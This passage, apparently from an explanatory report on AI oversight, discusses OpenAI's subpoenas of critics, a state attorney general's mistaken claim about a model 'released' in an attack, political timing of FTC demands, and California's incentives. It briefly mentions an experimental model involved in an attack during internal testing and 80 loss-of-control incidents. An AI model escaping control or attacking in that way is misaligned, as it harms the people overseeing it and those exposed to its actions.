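Private parties can also use legal force, sometimes against the people who expose problems. During Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of them, The Midas Project, says the company asked him to name every former employee his group had spoken to and say what the group had told them. He also says that insurers later turned his organisation down because of the news coverage. OpenAI has said it had reason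 to ask who was funding its critics. Even so, a former employee who read about this would hesitate to talk to a watchdog group.

Legal officials may lack technical knowledge. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model involved in the attack, although the attack happened during internal testing. An investigator who gets this wrong might ask for customer records when the important ones concern researchers. METR's assessors knew enough to notice that their data was incomplete, and they went back for the rest.

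Politics can also influence which companies officials pursue and when. FTC chairman Ferguson also serves on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulating it. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the same day the company was presenting to investors before its stock market listing. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had also received demands for documents.

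California officials have a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is therefore hard to explain as a way of protecting the state's finances. But Bonta is an elected official, and suing an unpopular company can win votes.

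OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out would be easier to judge if the state had published the questions it put to other developers. A regulator could send the same request to every developer above a set threshold, such as a request for a list of all loss-of-control incidents in the past year, using a common definition. That would make it harder to target a political opponent and would show whether 80 incidents is high or normal.
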